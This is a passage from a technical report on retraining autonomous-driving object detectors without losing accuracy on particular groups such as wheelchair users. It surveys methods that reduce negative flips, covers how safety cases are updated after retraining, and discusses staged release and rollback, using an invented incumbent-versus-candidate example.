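for N examples, or 8.7 points for 200 people and 2.7 points for 2,000. The invented incumbent misses 10% of its 200 wheelchair users. Even if no weight could move at all, the strongest guarantee that these 200 people could support is a miss rate of at most 18.7%. The guarantee also covers only average performance on the slice, so individual people could still become negative flips.

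### Evidence on detectors

The table compares what each repair requires and how researchers have tested it.

| Repair | What developers must supply | Side effects measured | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated or matched images | Subgroup labels for the training images | Accuracy on each subgroup | Birds, faces, digits, animals and skin lesions |
| Separate output layers | A list of shortcuts and a way to imitate changes in each | Accuracy when known shortcuts mislead | Artificial car scenes and ImageNet |
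| Interpolated weights | Two compatible models and data for choosing α | Average accuracy on other tasks, or negative flips | Image tasks with CLIP, and text |
| Lighter fine-tuning (BitFit and IA³) | Training data for the update | Negative flips | Text |
| Certified ranges | Examples of the behaviour to protect and a minimum accuracy | Guaranteed and measured accuracy on earlier tasks | Small digit networks and the final layers of larger ones |

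None of these experiments used an object detector. *Reparameterizing Your Object Detectors for Weight Space Programming* (November 2026) does use pretrained detectors, and changes their weights without gradient-based training. It can combine a detector's weights with information from a second model, such as one trained on a larger collection of objects. Its stated goal is the highest average precision on both familiar and unfamiliar data, which sets no limit on how much performance can drop in any one slice.

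Interpolation is probably the easiest of these repairs to try on a driving detector. A team that fine-tuned its candidate from the incumbent already has two related sets of weights, and could measure recall and false positives on every slice at about ten values of α. Each mixture may need its own confidence threshold, because changing the weights can shift all the scores. Many networks also store averages of their internal signals from training, and the team would have to recalculate these for the mixed weights. The team would still need to test the chosen mixture on separate data before release.

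## Can training preserve what the old model got right?

Ordinary retraining does not favour the old model's correct answers. The loss depends only on the labels and the new model's outputs, so two new models with the same average loss count as equally good even if one keeps nearly all of those answers and the other loses many. Several methods therefore add the old model's behaviour to the training objective. Unlike weight interpolation, most of them work even when the old and new models have different architectures.

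### A penalty on new errors

The simplest approach makes an error more costly if the old model had the example right. Bansal and colleagues train the new model on

L_c = L + λD

where L is the usual loss. D equals L on examples that the old model classified correctly and zero on all others. With λ = 2, an error on an example the old model got right costs three times as much as the same error elsewhere.

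They varied λ in their reoffending, hospital and loan models. At first, compatibility with the old model rose with little loss of predictive performance, but the last gains required a much larger loss. Developers could therefore avoid some, but not all, of the new errors with almost no loss of performance.

Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predicted probabilities, either on every example or only where the old model was right. Both versions did worse than the penalty. The old models were trained on only 200 examples, so their probabilities were poor targets to imitate.

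With large image networks, the order was reversed, and imitation worked much better than the penalty, probably because the old network was as accurate as the new one. Yan and colleagues tested the same penalty on ImageNet, where it cut the negative flip rate (NFR) only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, it raised NFR from 7.77% to 11.07%. They found it hard to choose a penalty weight that was large enough to matter but did not make the network memorise the training images.

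### Distilling the old model

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Those outputs contain more information than a label, because they include a score for every possible answer. Yan and colleagues' positive-congruent training aims to reduce errors and negative flips together. Its main method, focal distillation, adds a term to the loss for each image:

(α + βc) × ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

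Here z is a network's list of scores before they are converted to probabilities, and c is 1 if the old network was right and 0 otherwise. The last factor is half the squared distance between the old and new networks' lists. With α = 1 and β = 5, training pulls the new network towards the old one six times as strongly on images the old one got right as on images it got wrong.

Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet twice with different random seeds and compared the second network with the first. The positive flip rates below are calculated from their other figures.

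| Training method | Error of new model | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Penalty on new errors | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. It also removed two-thirds of the positive flips. Losing positive flips matters little when the only change is a new random seed, but it matters more when the update is meant to correct errors.

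### Why ensembles flip less

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. The last row of the table compares two ensembles, each made of 16 networks that differ only in their random seeds. They flip less often partly because they are more accurate, but most of the drop has other causes. Relative NFR, which adjusts for error rates, also fell, from 30.5% to 8.9%.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, explain the rest by how much an image's scores vary between training runs. If a single network's scores have covariance Σ, the average over m networks has covariance Σ/m. The difference between an old and a new ensemble then has approximately the distribution

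N(μ_old − μ_new, (Σ_old + Σ_new)/m)

where μ is the average score over all possible training runs. For two ensembles of the same design, the means are equal, so flips become rarer as m grows and almost disappear in very large ensembles. For different designs, the means can differ, and some flips remain however large the ensembles are. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 to check this account, and the measured differences fitted it well.

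Ensembles reduce random differences between model versions, but they don't fix weaknesses that every training run shares. Suppose the correct answer for an image outscores its nearest rival by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between training runs. A single network gets the image wrong 16% of the time, so replacing one network with another causes a negative flip, from right to wrong, 13% of the time. Averaging four networks halves the standard deviation and lowers the chance of a flip to about 2%. But if the correct answer loses by 1 point on average, averaging makes the error more consistent.

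Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute. Sixteen copies of the 5-millisecond detector in *AdaptAV*, run one after another, would take 80 milliseconds per image, while a camera at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds.

Zhao and colleagues therefore distil the ensemble into a single network for deployment. They train eight copies of the new design, average their scores, and train the single network to match that average on the ten highest-scoring classes. Distilling both models this way reduced NFR from 4.30% to 2.11% when ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18, close to the 1.95% for full ensembles. The new model's error rate also fell, from 24.66% to 23.10%.

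The method doesn't copy any particular deployed model, so it also helps over a series of releases. Across three successive designs, every pair of versions had an NFR between 2.0% and 2.3%, compared with 3.9% to 4.4% after ordinary training. The benefit is smaller if the deployed model had ordinary training, though an extra loss term that pulls the new network towards that model recovers some of the lost benefit.

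The main drawback is that each release requires training nine networks instead of one. Calculating the ensemble's outputs in advance would save some of this work, but it produced a less accurate network with more negative flips.

### Updates that add classes or resist attacks

When a driving team adds a class to its detector, such as electric scooters, the new class can cause negative flips because it competes with the old ones. Adding classes tends to reduce an answer's margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

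*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, published in November 2025, counters this by adding a constant k to the new classes' scores during training. Suppose k is 1.5 and an image of a cyclist scores 5 for "cyclist" and 4 for "scooter", a new class. Training treats the scooter score as 5.5, so the network must widen the gap between the two classes. The constant is removed after training, but the larger gap remains. Because this favours the old classes, the method also distils from both the old model and a separate network trained normally on all the classes.

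In a test that expanded a network from 500 ImageNet classes to 1,000, the method cut NFR on the old classes from 9.15% to 6.09%, compared with 7.55% to 8.09% for focal distillation and 7.61% for distilling an ensemble. The error rate on old classes fell from 28.40% to 24.68%, while the overall rate barely changed. Since the old and new classes have the same number of test images, the error rate on new classes must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. The method therefore protected the old classes partly by making more errors on the new ones, which were the reason for the update.

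Robustness-congruent adversarial training, by Angioni and colleagues, is for model updates that must also resist adversarial inputs. For each training image, it searches for the small alteration that causes the highest loss, then trains on the altered image. One distillation term keeps the network's outputs close to those of a more robust new model on all images, and another keeps them close to the old model's on altered images that the old model still classifies correctly.

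The table shows average changes over ten updates, relative to simply installing the more robust model.

| Training method | Test error | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent | −4.62 points | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Robustness-congruent | −1.62 points | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Robustness-congruent training avoided the loss of robustness that positive-congruent training causes, but it reduced robustness flips by an average of about four images per update on a test set of 2,000. The flips increased in three of the ten updates.

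### Keeping both models in service

Developers can also keep the old model running and choose between the two models' predictions. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) estimates for each input whether the new prediction should replace the old one. According to Zhao and colleagues, this reduces negative flips over a series of updates but needs several models available at once. When they adapted the rule to train a single network, the negative flip rate was 4.56%, no better than after ordinary training.

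*FlipGuard* (2024) describes two variants from language processing. Gated fusion mixes the predictions of the old and new models. In backward-congruent re-ranking, the new model generates several outputs and the old model's scores determine which one to use.

Switching between the old and new models works only if a signal shows when the new model is likely to be wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* considered sending risky inputs back to the old model, but found no reliable signal for identifying them. Neither the new model's confidence nor how far its output had moved from the old model's was reliable.

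Losses of correct answers can be easier to control when the update adds only one narrow decision. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) lets a model that answers questions about images also answer "none of the above". A simple classifier estimates whether the options include an answer to the question. If its score is below a threshold, "none of the above" replaces the model's answer; otherwise the answer stays the same. Zhang sets the threshold on separate data to keep the share of correct answers lost within a set limit.

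With a harm budget of 0.5%, the system lost 8 correct answers on 5,626 answerable questions, and correct abstention on unanswerable ones rose from 54.63% to 74.05%. Using the classifier's default threshold instead raised correct abstention to 92.16% but lost 298 correct answers. Limiting the harm therefore gave up about half of the improvement in abstention that the default threshold achieved.

A similarly limited change to a detector would be to keep all the incumbent's boxes and add the candidate's. In the invented example, the combined system would find the incumbent's 9,330 pedestrians plus the 346 that only the candidate finds, for a recall of 96.8%. Recall for wheelchair users would rise from 90% to 94%, and no pedestrian would become a negative flip. But the vehicle would have to run both networks, and the combined system would output the false positives of both. The step that merges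 duplicate boxes could also delete a correct one, especially in a crowd.

### Copied mistakes and slower repairs

A new network that learns to imitate the old one may learn its mistakes too. However, in Yan and colleagues' tests, imitating the old network only where it was right was much less effective than imitating it on all the images, including those it got wrong. NFR was 5.25% with the first approach (α = 0, β = 1) and 2.75% with the second (α = 1, β = 1), which worked best. They explain that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images to avoid negative flips.

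The effect is visible when the update is a real improvement, such as replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50. In that case, focal distillation cut new errors from 4.89% of images to 2.90%, but it also cut corrections from 9.28% to about 6.8%. That is about 20 fewer new errors and 25 fewer corrections per 1,000 images.

Focal distillation loses more of the new model's accuracy gain when the old model is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 trained on half of the ImageNet images, which had an error rate of 34.26%, with a ResNet-50 trained on all of them. Ordinary training lowered the error rate to 24.66%, but focal distillation lowered it only to 33.06%, losing most of the improvement. Yan and colleagues found a smaller loss in a similar test, with an error rate of about 28% for focal distillation and 24% for ordinary training, so the result depends on the details of training. Distilling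 an ensemble of models with the new architecture avoided the loss, giving an error rate of 23.15% and a lower NFR than focal distillation.

In the invented example, the incumbent detector misses 240 pedestrians at night. Distilling its outputs on similar training images would train the candidate to miss similar pedestrians. A team could set the distillation weight to zero on night images that the incumbent gets wrong and keep it unchanged on other images. The candidate could still learn the same error from dark daytime images, such as those from tunnels, so the team would have to check that the fix for night images still works.

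### Protecting each slice

Reducing the total number of negative flips doesn't guarantee fewer in any particular slice. Distillation could halve the invented candidate's 200 negative flips without removing any of the 28 among wheelchair users. The distillation term does little to prevent this, because wheelchair users are only 180 of the 9,330 pedestrians the incumbent finds. Yan and colleagues report their ImageNet results as rates over the whole test set, so the results don't show how evenly the benefit was spread.

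A per-slice constraint changes the objective to

minimise L_all(new) subject to L_s(new) − L_s(old) ≤ ε_s for every slice s

where L_s is the average loss on slice s and ε_s is the increase that developers will accept. Improvement at night can then no longer pay for a loss among wheelchair users. Loss is only a stand-in for recall, so a candidate can satisfy the constraint and still miss more people.

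A model retrained under a constraint to preserve the old model's correct predictions can satisfy it on training images but violate it on new ones. Angioni and colleagues analyse a constraint on all the examples the old model got right, and prove that the gap between training and new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of those examples. By that rule, the gap would be about seven times larger for a constraint on 180 wheelchair users than for one on 9,330 pedestrians.

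Developers could instead give each slice its own distillation weight. For wheelchair users to count as much in total as the 7,680 daytime pedestrians the incumbent finds, each would need about 43 times the weight of a daytime pedestrian. Weights that large can increase regressions. When Yan and colleagues raised β from 10 to 20, NFR rose from 2.39% to 6.94%, which is worse than with no distillation. Collecting more images of wheelchair users would probably be safer.

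Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, tested a per-slice objective on image classifiers. Their group-referenced method minimises the largest possible value of

Σ w_g × (L_g(new) − L_g(old))

over sets of group weights w_g, each of which must stay above a minimum. The groups that have improved least since the old model therefore get the most weight. Group DRO, by contrast, takes no account of the old model.

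The experiment resembles a slice repair. It uses face photographs in four groups, divided by gender and by whether the person is blond. The old model was trained on 40% of the training images, and the new one was trained on the same images plus all the remaining images of one group. The table shows the largest gain and largest loss in accuracy among the four groups, averaged over updates that each added images of a different group.

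| Retraining objective | Ordinary incumbent: gain | Ordinary incumbent: loss | Group-robust incumbent: gain | Group-robust incumbent: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 points | 4.7 | 5.5 | 48.3 |
| Group DRO | 53.1 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Group-referenced | 24.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Retraining can undo a repair. The group-robust incumbent was at least 90% accurate on every group, but ordinary retraining reduced accuracy on the worst-hit group by 48.3 points, or about half. The other two objectives each prevented most of this loss.

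Results were less clear on other data. With an ordinary incumbent, the group-referenced method reduced the largest loss from 7.7 to 5.0 points on CIFAR-10, but only from 3.7 to 3.6 on Waterbirds. A version that compared the models on each training example rather than each group generally did no better than ordinary retraining. Avoiding flips on the training images did not reliably prevent them on new ones.

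Protecting every slice can also prevent the repair. When the added images showed blond men, a group that standard classifiers often get wrong, ordinary retraining improved one group by 19.8 points and lost at most 0.8 on any other. The group-referenced method lost at most 0.4 but improved no group by more than 1.1. It did much better when the added images showed other groups, so this result may be partly due to chance. A team should still check that the slice it set out to repair has improved.

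### Applying these methods to detectors

None of the experiments in this section used an object detector or driving data. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* developed a training method to reduce negative flips in image retrieval, which is the closest to detection of the tasks tested. When Zhao and colleagues applied that method to ImageNet classification, it lowered the negative flip rate from 4.30% to 3.35% but raised the error rate from 24.66% to 26.56%.

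Adapting focal distillation to a detector would require decisions that don't arise in classification. A detector scores many regions of each image, and most contain nothing of interest. If developers gave extra weight to every region the old model got right, most of that weight would go to empty road and sky. They would have to weight pedestrians separately and decide whether a slightly misplaced box counts as right.

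Copying the old model's box positions also preserves their errors. If the old model places pedestrians one metre too close, distillation would tend to keep that bias, even if the update was meant to correct it.

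## What must a safety case do when the model changes?

Retraining a detector by any method produces a new model, but the safety case still describes the old one. Before releasing the new model, developers have to find out which parts of the safety case still hold for it and replace the parts that don't.

### The parts of a safety case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for autonomous systems, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, evidence is its factual basis, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A claim that developers treat as true without justification is an assumption. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, also include context, such as the operating limits within which a claim holds.

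One branch of the safety case for the invented detector might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds at least 85% of wheelchair users within 80 metres |
| Evidence | The incumbent found 180 of 200 wheelchair users in testing |
| Argument | The people in the test resemble those the vehicle will meet, so recall on the road should be similar |
| Context | City streets, with the cameras now fitted |
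| Assumption | The vehicle can always stop within 80 metres |

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives such a requirement for a stop-sign detector. The analysis starts with how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and how many it will meet. It then considers how many frames the vehicle needs to recognise a sign reliably and how far away it must start braking. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs, in the right place, in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. The distance depends on assumptions about top speed and braking, so a faster vehicle could need a new requirement even if the detector stayed the same.

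Retraining can instead leave the requirement unchanged but invalidate the evidence, because a test result applies only to the weights that engineers tested. In the invented example, the candidate has the same layers and cameras as the incumbent and must meet the same requirement, yet it finds only 160 of the 200 wheelchair users. Engineers could not have learned that from the incumbent's result or by reading the new weights.

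Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, give the same reason for doubting a safety case after retraining: even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably. They say that under current practice, developers would have to repeat the full assurance process and write a new safety case.

### Finding the damage and repairing it

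Kelly and McDermid divide safety case maintenance into a damage phase and a recovery phase. They draw the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram with the broadest claims at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In the damage phase, engineers mark the parts of the diagram that a change has put in doubt and follow the links from there. Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads upwards to every claim that relies on it. Doubt about context also spreads downwards, because lower claims inherit the context of the claims above them.

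These rules identify everything the change might affect, which is usually more than it does affect. An engineer then decides which items need attention. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, since a wrong decision can hide the real consequences of a change.

In the recovery phase, engineers start with the highest damaged claim and work down to the evidence. They can weaken a requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. Each remedy is also a change, so they have to check whether it causes further damage.

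The paper illustrates this with a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. A software tool calculated a worst-case response of 2.7 seconds, but engineers later found a flaw in the tool. The flaw undermined the calculation but not a separate set of tests, in which the slowest response was 2.4 seconds. The tests therefore still supported the main claim by a wide margin, and the engineers could repair the argument by correcting the tool and repeating the analysis.

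Kelly and McDermid recommend using both independent evidence and a safety margin to protect a safety case against change. They compare the margin to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs a change before the change reaches higher-level claims.

Neither using different kinds of test nor keeping a margin protects as well against retraining. If recorded footage, simulation and shadow mode all tested the incumbent, replacing it invalidates all the results. A margin helps only if the loss is smaller than the margin, and nobody knows the size of the loss until they have tested the candidate. The incumbent's recall for wheelchair users was five points above the requirement, but the candidate's is ten points lower than the incumbent's, which puts it five points below the requirement.

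Recovery can also be harder. In the reactor example, engineers could repeat the analysis without changing the reactor's software. But a driving team that retrains the detector again to restore recall for wheelchair users creates another new model and has to go back to the damage phase.

### What the standards add

The same two phases appear in ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, and in UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. According to *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, both standards call for a change impact analysis, which identifies the claims and evidence that a change has made invalid, followed by an update to the safety case. Neither standard gives concrete techniques for these steps, and safety engineers in industry still do them by hand.

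Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, which described 26 automated or partly automated approaches. Most could flag items that the change had not affected. Only two quantified the impact, and the review's comparison table lists none that handles new verification evidence or a changed operating environment. Since retraining always requires new verification evidence, these approaches would leave much of the work to engineers.

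Two newer documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover automated driving and AI more directly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has two clauses of about a page each, one on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and the other on retraining, re-validation, re-approval and redeployment. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and develops too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for building an argument for each project. It treats approval after retraining as a normal part of a system's life, but developers still have to justify how much old evidence they reuse.

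One of its requirements, as Hawkins describes, is that developers record the AI system's known weaknesses and the slices where each occurs. They report these to the engineers responsible for the larger system, who can add other protections. The incumbent's list would include pedestrians at night, and the candidate's would have to include wheelchair users.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the whole automated driving system. It includes change management, field monitoring and crash handling while vehicles are in operation. However, it exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, and ISO listed it for revision that December.

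### Searching for invalid evidence

A large safety case can contain hundreds of items, so researchers have tried to automate the search for those that a change affects. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) tags each piece of evidence and each assumption with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive". When something changes, engineers query a database for the relevant tags. Where possible, they also express the evidence as a formula or a measurement, so software can check whether it still holds.

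In the example, a factory vehicle brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. The safety case treats a false detection as a nuisance rather than a danger because it assumes that any vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance away. If the factory introduced heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, a search for "braking distance" would find this assumption.

Cheng and colleagues describe three possible outcomes of such a search. If all the evidence remains valid, engineers only need to update the values stored in the safety case. If some of it is no longer valid, they may be able to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. In the hardest case, the argument needs a new structure. That would happen if a model that labels every pixel replaced one that draws boxes around objects, because the two can make different kinds of errors.

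For a retrained detector, the most useful tag would be the exact version of the weights. A query for the incumbent's version would then return every result that came from running it. The query could still miss indirect dependencies. For example, engineers had set the planner's stopping distance to compensate for the incumbent's position error, and the query would not return that setting unless someone had recorded the reason.

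*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) applies a partly automated method to a pedestrian detector for automated driving. The method focuses on arguments that the developers used enough data. When the range of possible inputs changes, for instance because the vehicle will now drive in snow, the method identifies the affected datasets and performance requirements and recommends what to do about them.

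This method is the closest of these to the present problem, but it starts from a change in the inputs rather than in the weights. It also depends on a particular argument template for machine-learning components, as *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) points out. Cheng and colleagues built a research prototype, and Carlan and colleagues demonstrated their method on one component. Neither study shows how many invalid items such a search would miss in a driving fleet's safety case.

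### Reusing the parts that still hold

Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, which reuses the unaffected parts of a safety case and reassesses the rest. The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep most of a network's layers fixed and retrain the others on new data.

Developers first build a full safety case, then use its assumptions to design monitors. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, a monitor should report when the recogniser receives a child's voice. When a monitor raises an alarm, or when developers want to improve the model, engineers assess the effect on the safety case. They may be able to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining the model. If they do retrain, they plan the work to keep as much of the original safety case valid as possible, then repeat only the affected assurance activities.

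Much of the work a team would avoid repeating is on the data. If a team adds a small set of night images, it has to justify how it collected and labelled them, but it may not need to re-examine the labels on its older images. Picardi and colleagues suggest that the frozen parts of a network may not need new assurance either.

Freezing a layer preserves what it computes, but the retrained layers can use the result differently, so earlier evidence about the network's output may no longer hold. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network, and its reliance on watermarks and backgrounds still changed. Tests on each slice would therefore need repeating even if most of the weights stayed fixed.

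Reusing old results is easier to justify when the design limits the effects of an update, as when a night module is added to a frozen detector. Those results remain valid for images on which the module stays off, so the new work can concentrate on the module and the switch that activates it.

Transfer assurance remains a concept. Picardi and colleagues give short examples but no case study, and they acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring a model that has learned from new data. They also report no measurements of how much the approach reduces costs or how often it misses regressions.

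### Updating the evidence from the road

Other researchers want to keep a safety case current by adding evidence while the system operates. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and counts a component's successes and failures in each. If the vehicle estimates an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

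For r successes and s failures, and with no prior reason to expect either, the method calculates

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and colleagues tested this on a detector and 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people (about 65%), but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The expected success rate in those conditions was 6/24, or 25%, and the uncertainty was 0.083, about a thousand times higher than for the whole dataset. An engineer could use these figures to restrict driving in fog or to collect more foggy images before drawing a conclusion.

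The method counts all past observations equally, however old they are. Herd and colleagues warn that this can produce overconfident estimates if performance drifts. The problem is worse after the model's weights change, because the old observations come from a different model.

Suppose a retrained version of this detector finds only 55% of people in clear daylight, where the old version found 2,758 of 4,242. After another 1,000 people, of whom it finds 550, the combined estimate is

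(2,758 + 550 + 1) / (4,242 + 1,000 + 2) = 63.1%

The true rate has fallen by ten points, but the estimate has fallen by only two, and its uncertainty has gone down. Restarting the count at release would give an estimate of 55.0%. The team could keep its figures on how often each situation occurs, since the frequency of fog, for example, does not depend on the detector.

The study tested the method on a simulated component with known failure rates and on one detector using recorded images, not on a working fleet. It also treated every missed person as equally serious. More generally, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists rules for updating evidence after deployment as a research topic.

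### The night repair, worked through

The table shows a change impact analysis for the hypothetical detector, which developers have retrained to find more pedestrians at night. The cameras, planner and ODD are unchanged.

| Item in the safety case | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Keep | Missing a pedestrian is as dangerous as before |
| Sensor specification | Keep | The vehicle has the same cameras |
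| ODD and safety requirements | Keep | The vehicle drives in the same conditions |
| Labels on the test images | Keep | The correct answers do not depend on the detector |
| Running time | Keep after a quick check | The network does the same calculations, but extra boxes could slow later steps |
| Description of the training data | Revise | It must cover the new night images and their labels |
| Recall and false positives on every slice | Re-run | Every old result describes the incumbent |
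| Tests with glare, blur and sensor noise | Re-run | The candidate may be less robust |
| Runtime monitor thresholds | Recalibrate | The old thresholds fit the incumbent's outputs |
| Planner tests | Re-run | The planner may depend on the incumbent's errors |
| List of known weaknesses | Revise | Night may come off the list, and other slices may join it |
| Claim that no slice fell by more than its tolerance | Add | The old safety case had no candidate to compare |
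| Rollback plan | Add | The candidate may fail in ways that testing missed |

Even the items marked "keep" need a recorded reason, and the decision to keep them can change. For example, if the candidate model starts reporting shadows as pedestrians, the team may have to reconsider the danger of sudden braking in the hazard analysis.

Runtime monitors are easy to overlook when a model is retrained because nobody has changed them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how the SMIRK emergency braking system combines its safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a similar monitor measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds 10. Engineers chose that threshold because only 1% of ordinary images exceeded it with the incumbent model. Retraining changes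 the features, so typical distances might double or halve. The old threshold could then flag far too many ordinary images or hardly any strange ones. Engineers have to measure the distances again with the candidate model and choose a new threshold.

The planner tests matter for the same reason, because engineers set the planner's stopping distance to suit the incumbent.

The new claim about slices requires a direct comparison between the candidate and the incumbent, because a candidate can meet a fixed requirement and still perform worse than the incumbent. If the requirement for wheelchair users were 75% instead of 85%, the candidate's 80% would meet it, and the original claim would remain true despite a fall of ten points. The evidence should therefore include the flips and a non-inferiority test for every slice. A separate result should confirm that recall at night has improved.

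With the requirement at 85%, the wheelchair claim fails. The damage spreads to the claim that the detector meets all its requirements, and from there to the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Kelly and McDermid's three options for recovery offer little help in this case:

- The team could lower the requirement to 80%, but it would need a new argument that the extra misses are acceptable.
- It could restrict the context, but the company cannot keep wheelchair users off city streets.
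- It could look for more evidence, for instance that the vehicle's lidar detects the people its camera-based detector misses. That would support a claim about the whole vehicle rather than the detector.

If none of these works, the candidate has no valid safety case. Restricting the context could be more useful for the incumbent, whose main weakness is at night. The company could limit the incumbent to daytime driving while the team tries another repair.

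### Can a team afford to re-verify everything?

The main objection to repeating all this work is its cost. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, including a researcher from the driving company Wayve, describe manual upkeep of safety cases as slow, expensive and prone to inconsistencies, especially when systems change quickly. If re-verification takes months, vehicles keep driving with weaknesses that developers already know how to fix. Bloomfield and colleagues note that when a system has a critical flaw, leaving it unchanged may be riskier than changing it, so developers should examine both options.

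The earlier experiments with mislabelled characters and cropped photographs give good reason to doubt that the effects of retraining stay local. Reusing old evidence would save time, but it assumes that they do.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change to a robot or other physical AI system, though a minor change may then need only targeted regression tests. The paper adds that a better average score is not a sufficient reason to deploy an update. The size of an edit to a neural network, however, is a poor guide to whether the change is minor. How often the old and new versions disagree on unlabelled footage is a better one.

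Running the candidate on already labeled images takes little effort, so there is little reason to skip any slice. The team could reuse expert analyses that do not depend on the weights, and concentrate track tests and other expensive work on the slices where the versions disagree most. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise recommend more regression testing to compensate for the difficulty of tracing a change through a machine-learning component.

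#### Staged release

Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend starting with a limited deployment and expanding it in stages. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, each of which passes two wheelchair users a day, and installs the candidate on ten of them. In two weeks, those ten vehicles would pass 280 wheelchair users. If recall has fallen by ten percentage points, the candidate would miss about 28 more of them than the incumbent, compared with about 2,800 more if the company had installed it on the full fleet.

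A loss that large should become clear within the two weeks if the company labels the footage and also runs the incumbent on it. At the flip rates in the invented example, the company would expect about 39 negative flips and 11 positive ones. But ruling out a loss of more than two points would take a sample of about 7,100 people by the earlier approximation, or almost a year with ten vehicles. A small first stage limits the harm from a large regression, but it cannot replace slice testing before release.

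#### Keeping the incumbent available

A company can further limit the harm by keeping the previous model ready to reinstall, because reinstalling it can be faster than developing another fix. In its school-bus recall, Waymo finished installing the fix eight weeks after the first known case.

Rollback has to restore the incumbent detector's monitor thresholds and planner settings along with its weights. If engineers have adjusted the planner to suit the candidate's more accurate position estimates, reinstalling only the old detector would create an untested combination.

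If a company reinstalls the incumbent model, it may also have to restore the earlier operating conditions. Suppose it expanded into darker streets because the candidate performed better at night. The incumbent's safety case did not cover those streets, so the company would have to stop serving them after the rollback. It should identify these changes and test the rollback on a vehicle before release, because it may have little time to do either after a serious failure.

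#### Monitoring in service

Picardi and colleagues suggest several signs that a component may be failing. A pedestrian who disappears between frames or jumps to an impossible position indicates a perception error. Frequent emergency stops or requests for a human driver to take over may give warning before an accident. Developers can set limits on these events in advance and stop the rollout if the candidate model exceeds them.

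These signs are less useful for people the detector never reports, because there is no detection to disappear. Running the incumbent in shadow mode beside the candidate can reveal people only the incumbent detects, but this requires computing both networks' outputs.

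## May an update be released if it makes one slice worse?

The invented candidate misses 166 fewer people than the incumbent in the daytime, night and rain slices, but 20 more wheelchair users. If the requirement is 85% recall for wheelchair users, the candidate fails despite its gains in the other slices. If the requirement is 75%, which both versions meet, the company has to decide whether the gains justify the loss.

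The answer depends on which release rule the company adopts.

| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No slice may get worse | Keep the incumbent | Recall for wheelchair users fell |
| No slice may fall by more than two points | Keep the incumbent | It fell by ten points |
| Total risk must fall | Release the candidate | It misses 146 fewer people in total |
| Total risk must fall, and no group may bear an unreasonable share | Depends on the limit | Wheelchair users now have the highest miss rate |

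### No slice may get worse

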